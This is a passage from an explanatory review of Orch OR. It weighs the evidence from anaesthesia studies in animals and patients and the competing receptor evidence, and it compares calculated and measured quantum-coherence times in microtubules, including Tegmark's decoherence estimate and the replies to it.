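Four other rats never received epothilone. By the end of about 70 days of sessions, they too were taking 69 seconds longer. After a 41-day break they began a second series, and their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the rats on the drug. But in their first series their times had risen by only about 1 second a day, and the main group's times fell slightly before the injection. Tolerance may therefore account for only part of the effect. A second group on the same schedule, given dummy injections throughout, would have made this much clearer.

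How quickly rats lose consciousness also depends on how fast the gas reaches the brain. A drug that made rats breathe more shallowly would delay unconsciousness without changing the brain's sensitivity to the gas.

#### Mice and four other drugs

Ma and Wang write that a later study in mice "broadly replicated" the rat result. That study, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (Li, You and colleagues, 2025), avoided two of these problems. It compared treated mice with separate groups that received saline, and raised the isoflurane by 0.1 percentage points every 15 minutes, which gave the gas time to reach the brain. Each group had 11 or 12 male mice, and treatment lasted two to five weeks. The table gives the concentration at which half the mice lost their righting reflex.

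| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Treated mice | Saline mice | Change in dose needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises them | 0.75% | 0.97% | 23% lower |
| Vinblastine | Breaks them down | 0.74% | 0.98% | 24% lower |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises them | 1.05% | 0.98% | 7% higher |
| Morphine | Indirect | 1.16% | 0.97% | 20% higher |

Epothilone D belongs to the same family as the drug in the rat study and is one of the drugs that protected the tadpoles. In mice it made the anaesthetic work at a lower dose. According to Ma and Wang, Orch OR predicts that drugs which stabilise microtubules should delay or weaken anaesthesia. Epothilone D did the opposite. Only paclitaxel had the predicted effect, and the effect was small. Vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, had nearly the same effect as epothilone D.

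The two experiments differed too much for the mouse result to show that the rat result was wrong. The mice received epothilone D, a different epothilone from the one given to the rats. Their dose was 28 milligrams per kilogram over two weeks, about 37 times the single dose that most of the rats got. Epothilone D also altered the acidity and carbon dioxide level of the mice's blood. Li and colleagues suggest that the drugs act in different directions because they bind to tubulin at different places. They also acknowledge that saline wasn't an ideal comparison, because some of the drugs were given in other solvents.

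Morphine acts mainly on opioid receptors, yet it changed the isoflurane dose about as much as the microtubule drugs did. This calls for caution in interpreting the microtubule result, because long treatment with a strong drug can alter an animal's response to anaesthesia for many reasons.

#### Patients who have had taxanes

Paclitaxel is a taxane, a type of drug that stabilises the microtubules in cancer cells and so stops the cells from dividing. Khan and colleagues summarise a 2015 study of breast cancer surgery, which found that patients who had taken taxanes had a larger rise in blood pressure when the surgeon cut, and needed more opioid painkiller, than patients who had not. The two groups did not differ significantly in heart rate or in the amount of anaesthetic they received.

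That last finding matters most here, because patients whose brains resisted the gas should have needed more of it. Blood pressure and painkiller use have more to do with pain, and taxanes, which enter the brain poorly, often damage the nerves in the hands and feet. The patients had different illnesses, anaesthetics and taxanes, and Khan and colleagues agree that firm conclusions are hard to draw.

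Together, the tadpole and mouse results give fair support to the claim that changing microtubules can change an animal's sensitivity to an anaesthetic. This could happen in a simple way, without any quantum effect. GABA-A receptors attach to microtubules through linking proteins and need intact microtubules to work, according to *Computational Predictions of Volatile Anesthetic Interactions with the Microtubule Cytoskeleton*. A drug that alters microtubules could therefore alter anaesthesia through the receptors.

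### The evidence for receptors

GABA is the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. When it binds to a GABA-A receptor, a channel opens in the neuron's membrane and lets in chloride ions, which makes the neuron less likely to fire. Many anaesthetics keep the channel open longer. The review *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* describes this as isoflurane's main mechanism and reports that the current through the receptor increases with the dose.

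The best evidence comes from a mutation, β3(N265M), which changes one amino acid in one part of the receptor. Receptors with this change no longer respond to many anaesthetics. Mice with the mutation are hard to anaesthetise with etomidate, an injected drug. They pull away from pain at doses that keep normal mice still, and they get back on their feet sooner.

The mutation doesn't alter tubulin, so the receptor must be etomidate's main target. This is a problem for Orch OR because *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* reports that etomidate also shortens the distance excitons travel in microtubules. It presumably still does so in the mutant mice, yet they resist the drug. The case for microtubules lacks an experiment of this quality. Such an experiment would have to show that an animal resists anaesthesia when a small change in its tubulin keeps anaesthetics out of the tubulin's pockets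 but leaves the microtubules working.

The receptor evidence is weaker for gases. Wiest accepts that GABA-A receptors contribute to the effect of isoflurane, but points out that mice with defective receptors are only somewhat resistant to it. Lor, Perouansky and Pearce (2020), in *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, measured currents through the mutated receptors of one such strain, the β3(N265M) mice, and found that isoflurane still increased the currents, though less than normal. Isoflurane can therefore still anaesthetise these mice partly through GABA-A receptors, so their limited resistance doesn't show that it works mainly through something else.

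Other parts of the cell are involved too. Quintana, Morgan and colleagues (2012) write in *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4* that experiments on whole animals have not supported the idea that receptors are the only targets. Defects in complex I, part of the machinery mitochondria use to release energy from food, can make both worms and children unusually sensitive to anaesthetic gases. Isoflurane also activates neurons that promote sleep and reduces the release of transmitters at synapses. Other researchers have traced the reduced transmitter release to mitochondria or to a protein called syntaxin 1A, not to microtubules.

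Most researchers therefore think that anaesthetic gases work through several targets. If those targets are all oily pockets in proteins, we would still expect potency to follow solubility in oil. Wiest objects that the pockets would all have to be very similar. That is true, but the halothane experiments found about 70 proteins that bind the gas at clinical doses.

This account less easily explains why doses add up so neatly. Cyclopropane acts more on NMDA receptors, which excite neurons. Blocking excitation and boosting inhibition would both quieten a neuron, so half doses of two gases could plausibly reinforce each other, but that doesn't explain why the total comes so close to one full dose for so many pairs of gases. Microtubules would explain it if they were the common target, but no experiment so far shows that they are, and the etomidate mice show that at least one anaesthetic acts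 mainly through a different target.

Orch OR could still be true even if every anaesthetic acted mainly on receptors. In the theory, synapses feed information into the microtubules, so a drug that blocked synaptic signalling would stop that input from orchestrating the microtubules' quantum activity. But anaesthesia would then fit Orch OR no better than it fits theories that explain consciousness by signalling between neurons alone.

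### Whether the effect is quantum

Anaesthetics bind to dozens of proteins, yet at moderate doses they remove consciousness and leave most other functions alone. Wiest argues that a quantum theory explains this selectivity and other theories don't. On his account, weak binding is enough to disrupt a delicate entangled state but has little effect on proteins that aren't part of one. This explanation is coherent, but if the state is that fragile, it is harder to see how it would survive constant jostling by water molecules in a warm cell. Even without a quantum state, a network of neurons could be unusually easy to disrupt if consciousness depends on distant areas of the brain staying in contact.

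#### The 613-terahertz model

The most specific quantum proposal is the computer model by Craddock and colleagues. It starts from two gases, F6 and TFMB, that break the Meyer–Overton correlation. Both dissolve well in oil and so ought to be anaesthetics, but neither is, and a successful theory should explain why.

The model treats the electrons in each ring of tryptophan, tyrosine and phenylalanine as a charge on a spring. If an electric field easily displaces the charge, the spring is soft and the charge oscillates slowly. In symbols,

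ω = √(e²/mα),

where ω is the angular frequency, e and m are the charge and mass of an electron, and α is the ring's polarisability, a measure of how easily its charge shifts. The rings are close enough to pull on one another, so they have collective oscillations, as linked pendulums do. In tubulin, the calculated frequencies lie between 480 and 700 terahertz (trillions of cycles a second).

The team then placed eight anaesthetics, along with F6, TFMB and flurothyl (a gas that causes seizures), at nine likely binding sites in tubulin. Each gas molecule acts as one more charge on a spring and shifts the frequencies of the others. The anaesthetics lowered the frequency most clearly near 613 terahertz, and the size of the largest shift tracked their potency almost perfectly (R² = 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). F6 and TFMB raised the frequency there. Flurothyl behaved like the anaesthetics,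 which is reasonable because it anaesthetises mice at high doses.

The model correctly separates F6 and TFMB from the anaesthetics, which counts in its favour, although two gases make a small test. The close fit is less impressive because the main gas property in the calculation is polarisability, which is already known to correlate with potency. The team also chose the 613-terahertz band because the effect was clearest there. With only eight anaesthetics and thousands of possible comparisons between sites and frequencies, some close fits are likely to occur by chance.

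Wiest says that no other candidate target reproduces the Meyer–Overton correlation in this way, as do Roeloffs and Tuszynski, but Craddock and colleagues ran the calculation only on tubulin. They call for tests on GABA-A and other receptors to see whether the effect is specific to tubulin. Any protein with enough of these rings might give a similar result, perhaps at other frequencies.

The small size of the effect is a further problem. The shifts are at most about 100 gigahertz in an oscillation of 613 terahertz, or one part in 6,000. That is equivalent to about 1/65 of kT, the energy of random thermal motion at body temperature. The team says that the biological meaning of the shift needs further investigation, and that current instruments could not measure the underlying change in a protein. The oscillation itself corresponds to blue light and has an energy of about 95 kT, so heat can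 neither obscure nor excite it, and there is very little blue light inside the skull to excite it. The London forces in the model don't need excitation, because they arise from fluctuations that are always present. But these forces also hold many ordinary liquids together, so their presence is not a sign of an entangled state across the brain.

Their own suggestion about the shift's possible effect is fairly conventional. They think an anaesthetic could weaken the attraction between tubulin dimers and slow microtubule assembly, which might help to explain why some patients have memory problems after surgery.

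#### Xenon with and without nuclear spin

Xenon is a chemically inert gas and an anaesthetic. Its isotopes have the same number of electrons but different numbers of neutrons. Xenon-129 and xenon-131 have nuclear spin, while xenon-132 and xenon-134 have none. In 2018 Li, Lu and colleagues tested xenon isotopes on mice and found that those with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics. Khan and colleagues report that polarisability could not account for the difference.

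This result is surprising because nuclear spin should make almost no difference if xenon works only by occupying a pocket. The isotopes also differ in mass, but only by a few per cent. Khan and colleagues suggest that nuclear spin could promote entanglement between electrons. On this view, the isotopes with spin are weaker anaesthetics because they partly preserve the quantum state that xenon would otherwise disrupt.

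Another quantum explanation, based on radical pairs, requires much less. In a radical pair, two molecules each have an unpaired electron, and the two electron spins start out linked. A nearby nucleus with spin acts on one electron's spin and changes how the two are aligned, which affects the chemical reaction that follows. Biologists have proposed the same mechanism for the magnetic compass of birds. In a 2022 abstract listed on QxMD, Hadi Zadeh-Haghighi and Christoph Simon write that a radical-pair model can explain the xenon result. They connect the model to microtubules through reactive oxygen compounds, which affect how stable the tubes are.

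A radical pair is a quantum system of two electrons. It doesn't need billions of entangled dimers, gravitational collapse or a shared state between neurons. The xenon result may therefore show that spin matters in anaesthesia without being evidence for or against the mechanism a builder would copy from Orch OR. The radical-pair model predicts that magnetic fields should change the dose of anaesthetic an animal needs, which others can test. Repeating the isotope experiment in another laboratory would also be valuable, because so much depends on it.

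Khan and colleagues mention two more results as support. In fruit flies, anaesthetics disturb electron spins, and do so differently in mutants that resist anaesthesia. This result is relevant to spin but doesn't implicate microtubules. In the second, isoflurane and sevoflurane interacted with entangled photon pairs at the wavelength tested, but diethyl ether did not. Surgeons used diethyl ether as an anaesthetic for about a century, so this interaction can't be what makes a gas an anaesthetic.

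#### A test in living brains

Nobody has yet shown that the loss of a quantum state in microtubules causes the loss of consciousness. Ma and Wang point out that the effect of anaesthetics on microtubules should follow the Meyer–Overton correlation across many anaesthetics, and that this has been shown only in computer models.

Khan and colleagues propose looking for the vibration with spectroscopy, by recording how the brain tissue of living animals responds to different frequencies when they are awake and when they are anaesthetised. A peak that belongs to microtubules should shift or shrink when the animal loses consciousness. Researchers could repeat the measurement with several gases of different potency, and with F6 and TFMB, which should not change the peak. They could also give etomidate to mice with the β3(N265M) mutation. If the peak shrank while those mice were still awake, the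 peak could not be a reliable sign of consciousness. If it shrank only when they lost consciousness, microtubules would be a much stronger candidate, but the cause could still be the silencing of receptors. Even if changes in the peak matched changes in consciousness perfectly, the vibration could be either quantum or classical, because a gas can dampen both kinds.

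## How long quantum states last in microtubules

The main version of Orch OR needs a superposition in microtubules to last 25 milliseconds, one cycle of a 40-hertz gamma wave. The version with beat frequencies could work with about a millionth of a second. Nobody has measured how long a superposition in a microtubule lasts, but physicists have calculated times from 10⁻¹⁶ seconds to a tenth of a second. Experimenters have measured how long microtubules keep the energy they absorb from light. A molecule can keep its energy long after it has lost its coherence, so these measurements don't show that coherence lasts, though defenders of quantum theories often cite them as evidence that it does.

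### Tegmark's calculation

The best-known estimate comes from Tegmark's *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999). He used a model of how signals might travel along a microtubule, in which the dimers' dipoles all point one way up to a certain place on the tube and the opposite way beyond it. The boundary, or "kink", is a few dimers wide and can move at more than a metre per second. Tegmark estimated how long a kink could stay in a superposition of two places.

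The kink carries electric charge. In the model, 18 calcium ions sit on each of the tube's 13 columns, and each ion has two positive charges, which makes 468. The dipoles reverse at the kink, and this doubles the figure to about 940. A kink in one place pushes on an ion in the surrounding fluid slightly differently from a kink in the other place. The ion's motion then carries a record of where the kink is, which destroys the coherence. Tegmark's formula for the time this takes is

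τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s),

where a is the distance from the kink to the ion, m is the ion's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. N is the number of charges in the kink, q is the charge of an electron, g is the constant in Coulomb's law, and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. The time grows as the cube of a because only the difference between the two pushes matters, and that difference shrinks quickly with distance.

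Tegmark put the nearest ion about 26 nm away, rounded this to the tube's diameter, D, of 24 nm, and used 24 nm for s as well. The formula then simplifies to D²√(mkT)/(N g q²). For a sodium ion at body temperature, √(mkT) is 1.3 × 10⁻²³ in SI units, and g q² is 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸. With a thousand charges (N = 1,000), the result is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, which Tegmark gives as roughly 10⁻¹³. Orch OR's 25 milliseconds is 250 billion times as long as Tegmark's rounded figure.

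He considered this generous to the quantum theories. He counted only the nearest ion, although about a thousand others are almost as close. He also ignored collisions with water molecules, because some theorists think the water around a microtubule is ordered and belongs to the quantum state.

Tegmark also calculated that a whole neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would stay coherent for about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. In that state, about a million sodium ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once. Defenders of Orch OR accept this result, because their theory doesn't put firing into a superposition. But Tegmark concludes from it that if our experiences correspond to patterns of firing, even a perfectly shielded quantum system would lose its coherence as soon as it exchanged information with the neurons. Hameroff and Penrose's alternating phases are meant to avoid this, but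 the shielding still has to last for each whole quantum phase.

### The reply and its revised time

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong object. The kink comes from a classical model, and nobody had proposed it as Orch OR's quantum state. In the theory at the time, each dimer was in a superposition of two shapes, and the positions of its atomic nuclei differed between them by only about the width of a nucleus. They therefore replaced the 24 nm separation with a few femtometres. This change alone makes the calculated lifetime roughly ten million times longer.

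They also objected to treating the kink as a lump of bare charge. Charges on tubulin attract opposite charges from the fluid, and these cancel most of the electric field within about a nanometre, an effect called screening. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski therefore described tubulin by its dipole moment p and added a factor ε for the way water weakens electric forces:

τ ≈ ε a⁴√(mkT) / (3 g q p s).

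They set ε at 10, although it can reach 80 in pure water, and measured the distance from the tube's axis to the nearest ion, which gives 14 nm. They calculated that the quantum state would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That would be long enough for the beat-frequency version of Orch OR, but it is 250 to 2,500 times too short for the main version.

To close this gap, they proposed that a gel of the protein actin forms around bundles of microtubules during the quantum phase. The gel and the ordered water on its surfaces would keep disturbances hundreds of nanometres away, so coherence would last 10 to 100 milliseconds. However, they cite evidence only for several layers of ordered water next to a surface, which would be a few nanometres thick. Small ions can also diffuse through the water in a gel. The estimate of 10 to 100 milliseconds therefore depends on an ion-free zone that nobody has shown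 to exist.

#### The odd effect of temperature

Both formulas contain √T, so they imply that a colder microtubule loses coherence sooner, and at absolute zero loses it immediately. Real quantum devices stay coherent longer when colder, which is why engineers cool them. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski took this discrepancy as a sign that Tegmark's reasoning was flawed.

The odd result comes from one of Tegmark's cautious choices. In his equations, coherence disappears faster if the ion's position is more spread out. He gave the ion the smallest spread the uncertainty principle allows, about ħ/√(mkT), which shrinks as the temperature rises. A real ion in warm water has a larger spread, so the calculated time is, if anything, too long.

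Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, showed that the formula holds only while the spread is much smaller than the distance to the ion. For extreme cold, they derived a different formula, in which coherence lasts longer as the temperature falls. At body temperature, the minimum spread is about 0.008 nm and the distance is 26 nm. The two become equal only at about 30 millionths of a kelvin. The objection is therefore correct near absolute zero, but it doesn't undermine the estimate for a brain.

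#### Whether the revised time holds up

Tegmark had already explained why he left out screening. The ions closest to a charge screen it from the rest of the fluid, but they also contribute most to decoherence. They can screen the kink from distant ions only by moving in response to it, and their positions then carry information about where the kink is.

The femtometre separation is a bigger problem. It describes how far the nuclei move, but ions in the fluid respond to electric charge, and in the 2014 version of Orch OR the electrons move much further than the nuclei. For one electron displaced by a nanometre, Tegmark's formula gives a decoherence time of between one and two nanoseconds, using the 14 nm distance and the screening factor of 10 from the reply. Similarly, Rosa and Faber got about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds when they used the dipole formula but kept Tegmark's separation.

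The revised time is also for a single dimer, while the theory's main example has 20 billion dimers in one superposition. In Tegmark's equations, independent disturbances divide the time by the square root of their number, which is about 140,000 if each dimer has its own nearest ion. The revised 10⁻⁴ seconds then becomes less than a nanosecond, and the estimate for the displaced electron falls to about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, close to Tegmark's original figure.

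None of these numbers is precise. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski point out that the derivation assumes coherence disappears before the kink or the ions have moved much. In 10⁻⁴ seconds, a sodium ion in water diffuses several hundred nanometres, so their own revised figure also lies outside the range where the formula applies. They were right that Tegmark calculated the lifetime of a state Orch OR doesn't use, but they haven't shown that the state it does use would last for microseconds, let alone milliseconds.

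Estimates from other models vary widely and don't settle the question. Rosa and Faber list decoherence times of 10⁻⁹ seconds for a microtubule disturbed by an ion and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for one of their dipole calculations. They conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they think another quantum theory of the brain could still work if decoherence replaced gravitational collapse. In the cavity model, coherence could last up to 10⁻⁴ seconds under some assumptions.

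Naskar and Joarder (2023), in *Quantum decoherence in Microtubules*, treat the tubulin dimer as a two-state system in contact with a warm environment. Their formula for how long coherence lasts is ħ/(πC₀kT), which at body temperature is about 8 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) divided by C₀. The number they print, 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ seconds multiplied by C₀, doesn't follow from the formula. C₀ measures how strongly the surroundings affect the dimer, and they leave its value to future work. For coherence to last 25 milliseconds, C₀ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which means almost complete isolation. In their second model, where the surroundings consist of spins, coherence survives if the dimer switches between its two states strongly enough to overcome the disturbance from the spins, but they don't know whether real tubulin does.

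### Fröhlich condensation

Lasers stay coherent at room temperature because they receive a continuous supply of energy. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski suggest that the energy cells release by splitting GTP could protect coherence in microtubules in a similar way. The idea goes back to Herbert Fröhlich, who argued from 1968 onwards that living cells could channel energy from many vibrations into one. Hameroff's microtubule automata use this proposed vibration as their clock.

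Energy in a vibration comes in equal packets, or quanta. In a warm object without any extra energy supply, a vibration of frequency ν contains on average

n = 1/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

quanta, where h is Planck's constant. Fröhlich added a steady supply of energy and let the surroundings pass quanta from one vibration to another. In his model, hν is then replaced by roughly hν − μ, where μ rises with the energy supply but always stays below the energy of the lowest vibration. Take two vibrations at 100 and 110 gigahertz. At body temperature they normally contain about 64 and 58 quanta. If the supply raises μ to the equivalent of 99.9 gigahertz, they contain about 65,000 and 640. Most of the energy has collected in the lowest vibration, and physicists call this Fröhlich condensation.

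In 2009, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues distinguished weak, strong and coherent condensation. In the weak form, one vibration gets more than its normal share of the energy, which might speed up some chemical reactions in cells. In the strong form, a single vibration holds an enormous amount of energy. In the coherent form, which they thought Orch OR needed, that energy is also in a single quantum state. They found that a coherent condensate would need far too much energy to exist in a cell and would be extremely fragile. Their conference abstract, *The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible*, concludes that no biologically feasible revision of the theory could produce a quantum processor.

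Salari, Tuszynski and colleagues (2010), in *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems*, replied that Reimers and colleagues had mistakenly replaced a temperature-dependent quantity with a constant, which makes the rate of energy loss infinite near absolute zero. Salari and colleagues also considered the "effective temperature" in the analysis badly defined. The first point resembles the complaint about Tegmark's formula and has the same weakness. In a cell at 310 kelvin, the quantity has one value, so a constant can represent it if the value is right. The reply shows at most that the case against condensation was incomplete, not that microtubules meet the conditions for it.

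Salari and colleagues also calculated how quickly a dimer would lose coherence by giving off heat radiation. For a dimer in two places at once, 8 nm apart, this would take about a million seconds, or more than eleven days. The water molecules and ions around the microtubule, rather than heat radiation, are therefore the problem.

Condensation has become more accepted since then, but mostly as a classical effect. A 2026 review, *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics*, describes a fully classical model in which energy also collects in the lowest vibration once the supply is large enough. Another 2026 article, *Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology*, says that experimental evidence of condensation has been accumulating for several proteins. By contrast, a 2021 paper, *Probing the existence of non-thermal Terahertz radiation induced changes*, calls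 such effects of terahertz radiation on living matter controversial and largely unexplored.

If classical equations can produce the effect, finding it in microtubules wouldn't show that they contain a superposition. The comparison with lasers doesn't show this either. The light waves in a laser are in step, but Orch OR needs a superposition of two distinct arrangements of tubulin, and pumping in energy doesn't by itself protect the superposition.

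### What the optical experiments measured

The tryptophan in tubulin absorbs ultraviolet light. The absorbed energy forms an exciton, which can move to another tryptophan before it escapes as light or heat. Suppose that an exciton is equally likely to be on tryptophan A or tryptophan B. It might be in a superposition of the two, or it might be on one of them without our knowing which. Physicists tell these cases apart with a density matrix, which for two sites has four entries:

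- superposition: ½, ½ / ½, ½
- one or the other: ½, 0 / 0, ½

The first and last numbers in each line are the chances of finding the exciton on A and on B, and they are the same in both cases. The middle two numbers show the coherence. Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* that looking only at the chances can therefore mislead, especially in a microtubule that interacts with its surroundings. An exciton may appear to be spread over many tryptophans when it is on just one and we don't know which.

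#### Energy that travels 6.6 nanometres

In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra and colleagues attached a dye to microtubules that takes energy from tryptophan. The more dye they added, the sooner the tryptophans stopped glowing. The dye worked better in assembled microtubules than in loose tubulin, because it also received energy from tryptophans further away. The team calculated from these results that excitons travel about 6.6 nm. Etomidate reduced the distance to 5.6 nm and isoflurane to 5.8 nm.

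The distance is greater than the standard theory of energy transfer predicts, but long-lived coherence isn't the only possible explanation. Published structures of tubulin show that neighbouring tryptophans are 1.3 to 1.8 nm apart (Echternach, 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*). In a random walk, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. With steps of 1.5 nm, an exciton needs only about 19 hops to get 6.6 nm from its start, and it can make them without coherence between one hop and the next. An anaesthetic that shifted the tryptophan rings slightly or drained some of the energy would shorten this kind of walk too.

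Roeloffs and Tuszynski write that the experiment showed quantum states lasting up to 5 nanoseconds at room temperature. The tryptophan stays excited for a few nanoseconds, as it also does when dissolved in water. Echternach mentions a coherence time of about 10⁻⁸ seconds, inferred from the same experiment by assuming Orch OR's framework, and says this estimate depends on the model. The experiment didn't measure how long an exciton keeps its phase coherence.

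#### Superradiance

Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, measured tryptophan's quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed light that it re-emits. The yield was 12.4 per cent for free tryptophan, 6.8 per cent for tubulin dimers and 17.6 per cent for microtubules, so it more than doubled when dimers assembled into microtubules.

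Superradiance could explain the increase, because faster emission leaves less time for energy to escape as heat. If the rate of heat loss stays the same, the emission rate is proportional to Q/(1 − Q), where Q is the yield. This ratio is 0.142 for free tryptophan and 0.214 for microtubules, so the tryptophans in a microtubule would emit about 1.5 times as fast as free ones, or 2.9 times as fast as those in loose dimers. But the yield would also rise if assembly reduced the heat loss. Measuring how long the glow lasts could distinguish the two explanations, because faster emission would shorten it and slower heat loss would lengthen it.

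The much larger effects that people often quote come from the team's computer models, in which large bundles of microtubules emit light up to about 7,000 times as fast as a single tryptophan. At that rate the light would come out in less than a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), so strong superradiance means a very short-lived state. The models also contain "subradiant" states, which barely emit and could last longer, but only if contact with the surroundings didn't destroy them first.

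According to Roeloffs and Tuszynski, the models show that larger networks tolerate disorder better, whereas the usual worry is that larger systems lose coherence more easily. However, the disorder they describe is static, consisting of fixed differences between tryptophans equivalent to about five times kT. Decoherence comes mainly from surroundings that change from moment to moment, so tolerance of static disorder doesn't tell us how well the networks would withstand it. Gassab and colleagues say that models of this kind still need to include those thermal fluctuations.

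#### Delayed luminescence and ferritin

At a conference in April 2022, Tuszynski reported experiments in which microtubules that had absorbed blue light kept glowing faintly after the light was turned off. Loose tubulin took hundreds of milliseconds to give off half of this light, and microtubules took more than a second. Anaesthetics reduced the effect by about a fifth.

These are the only measurements on microtubules that reach Orch OR's timescale, but they don't show that a quantum phase lasted that long. Glow-in-the-dark toys shine for hours because their material traps energy and releases it slowly, but that energy has no fixed phase relation with anything by the time it comes out. Showing coherence would require interference between light from different parts of the microtubule. Gassab and colleagues propose a similar test for excitons.

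Another objection concerns ferritin, the protein in which cells store iron. Its iron core absorbs ultraviolet light over a wide range of wavelengths, so ferritin close to a microtubule could take up the energy of an exciton or absorb the emitted light. Purified microtubule samples contain little or no ferritin, so the objection casts doubt on whether the same thing happens in neurons, but not on the measurements themselves. How much it matters depends on how much ferritin is within a few nanometres of a microtubule. Repeating the experiments with realistic amounts of ferritin would test the objection.

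### What happened to coherence in photosynthesis

Defenders of Orch OR often cite photosynthesis as proof that coherence survives in warm, wet tissue. In 2007, experiments on a light-harvesting protein from bacteria showed oscillating signals at 77 kelvin, and in 2010 another team reported similar signals in proteins from marine algae at room temperature. Many researchers took these signals as evidence that excitons moved through the proteins as coherent waves.

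Researchers have since attributed much of the long-lived signal to molecular vibrations, or to vibrations mixed with electronic states. In 2017 Duan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the bacterial protein near room temperature and found that the electronic coherence lasted only about 60 femtoseconds. The debate continues, and Echternach notes that detailed simulations published in 2025 found persistent quantum effects that simpler models had missed.

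Photosynthesis still shows that warm proteins can have quantum effects, but it gives much less support to Orch OR than it once seemed to. Even the early, more optimistic interpretations had these effects lasting around a picosecond or less, and 25 milliseconds is at least 25 billion times as long.

### Signs of entanglement in brain scans

Proponents of Orch OR cite magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain by Kerskens and López Pérez, who borrowed their argument from proposals to test whether gravity is a quantum phenomenon. The argument is that if an unknown system can entangle two known quantum systems, the unknown system can't be purely classical. Their known systems were the nuclear spins of hydrogen in the brain's water, and the unknown one was whatever brain activity connected them.

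Kerskens and López Pérez used a scanning method that suppresses the ordinary MRI signal, and in 2022 they reported bursts of signal in time with the volunteers' heartbeats. The bursts resembled an electrical brain response to the heartbeat and faded when a volunteer fell asleep. The researchers concluded that consciousness-related processes in the brain had entangled the spins.

Critics reply that ordinary magnetic interactions between hydrogen nuclei can produce signals of this type without entanglement. Blood flow and small movements of the brain also follow the heartbeat, and they change when someone falls asleep. The argument works only if the signal can't have a classical cause, and the scans haven't ruled one out.

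The timescale is not surprising, because hydrogen spins in brain tissue keep their phase for around a tenth of a second, which every MRI scan relies on. Nuclear spins keep their phase this long because they interact very weakly with their surroundings. The electrons in tubulin interact much more strongly, so we can infer little about their coherence from that of water's nuclear spins.

### The case for measuring it directly

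Echternach argues that the most useful next step is to measure coherence in microtubules directly. He bases his case partly on a 2025 experiment in which water trapped between flat surfaces about 1.5 nm apart had a dielectric constant of about 1,030 along the surfaces, compared with 74 in thicker layers. If similar water surrounds the tryptophans in a microtubule, it could shield them from electrical disturbances. Echternach multiplies Tegmark's estimate of 10⁻¹³ seconds by (1,030/74)², or about 194, and gets about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds.

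The calculation has problems. In Tegmark's derivation, the time is proportional to the dielectric constant, not its square, so the same ratio would lengthen it only 14 times. Echternach also says that Tegmark assumed the screening of ordinary water, but Tegmark assumed no screening. The most important problem is that the surfaces in the experiment were flat and chemically inert, while tubulin is rough and covered in charges. Echternach acknowledges that nobody knows whether the result carries over to proteins, and that water next to proteins often has a lower dielectric constant than ordinary water.

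The experiment he proposes is useful whether or not his estimate is right. In two-dimensional electronic spectroscopy, researchers hit a sample with extremely short laser pulses and map the frequencies it absorbs against those it emits. If two electronic states keep a fixed phase relation, certain peaks in the map oscillate as the delay between pulses changes. How long the oscillation lasts gives the coherence time.

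Vibrations can make the same peaks oscillate, as the photosynthesis researchers learned. As controls, Echternach therefore suggests replacing particular tryptophans with other amino acids, swapping ordinary water for heavy water, or adding an anaesthetic and washing it out again. His hypothesis also predicts that coherence lasts longest where the water layer is 1 to 1.5 nm thick and falls off in layers thicker than about 4 nm. If the signal never lasts longer than 10⁻¹³ seconds, he would rule out a functional role for quantum states in microtubules.

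A positive result would be important for biophysics, but Echternach expects the states to last tens of picoseconds at most, about a billion times less than the 25 milliseconds Orch OR needs. The method also measures states excited by an ultraviolet laser. Orch OR's superposition has to form in tubulin that hasn't been excited by light, so looking for it would require a different experiment.

The table puts the main times in order.

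| What the time refers to | Time | How we know it | Does it show lasting coherence in microtubules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic coherence in a photosynthetic protein | About 60 femtoseconds | Measured | No, it is brief and in another protein |
| Kink in two places, from Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ seconds | Calculated | No |
| Strong superradiance in large bundles | Under 1 picosecond | Calculated | No, the light escapes very quickly |
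| Tryptophan shielded by confined water, from Echternach | 20 picoseconds | Calculated | No, and the shielding is untested |
| Dipole with Tegmark's separation, from Rosa and Faber | 0.1 nanoseconds | Calculated | No |
| Excited tryptophan in microtubules | A few nanoseconds | Measured | No, this is how long the energy stays |
| *Needed by Orch OR with beat frequencies* | *About 1 microsecond* | | |
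| Dimer in two shapes, from Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski | 0.01 to 0.1 milliseconds | Calculated | Only if the femtometre separation is right |
| The same, with an actin gel | 10 to 100 milliseconds | Calculated | Only if the gel also keeps ions away |
| *Needed by the main version of Orch OR* | *25 milliseconds* | | |
| Hydrogen spins in the brain's water | About 100 milliseconds | Measured | No, these are not microtubule states |
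| Delayed luminescence | Hundreds of milliseconds to over a second | Measured | No, trapped energy can escape slowly without coherence |

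## How much matter gravitational collapse requires

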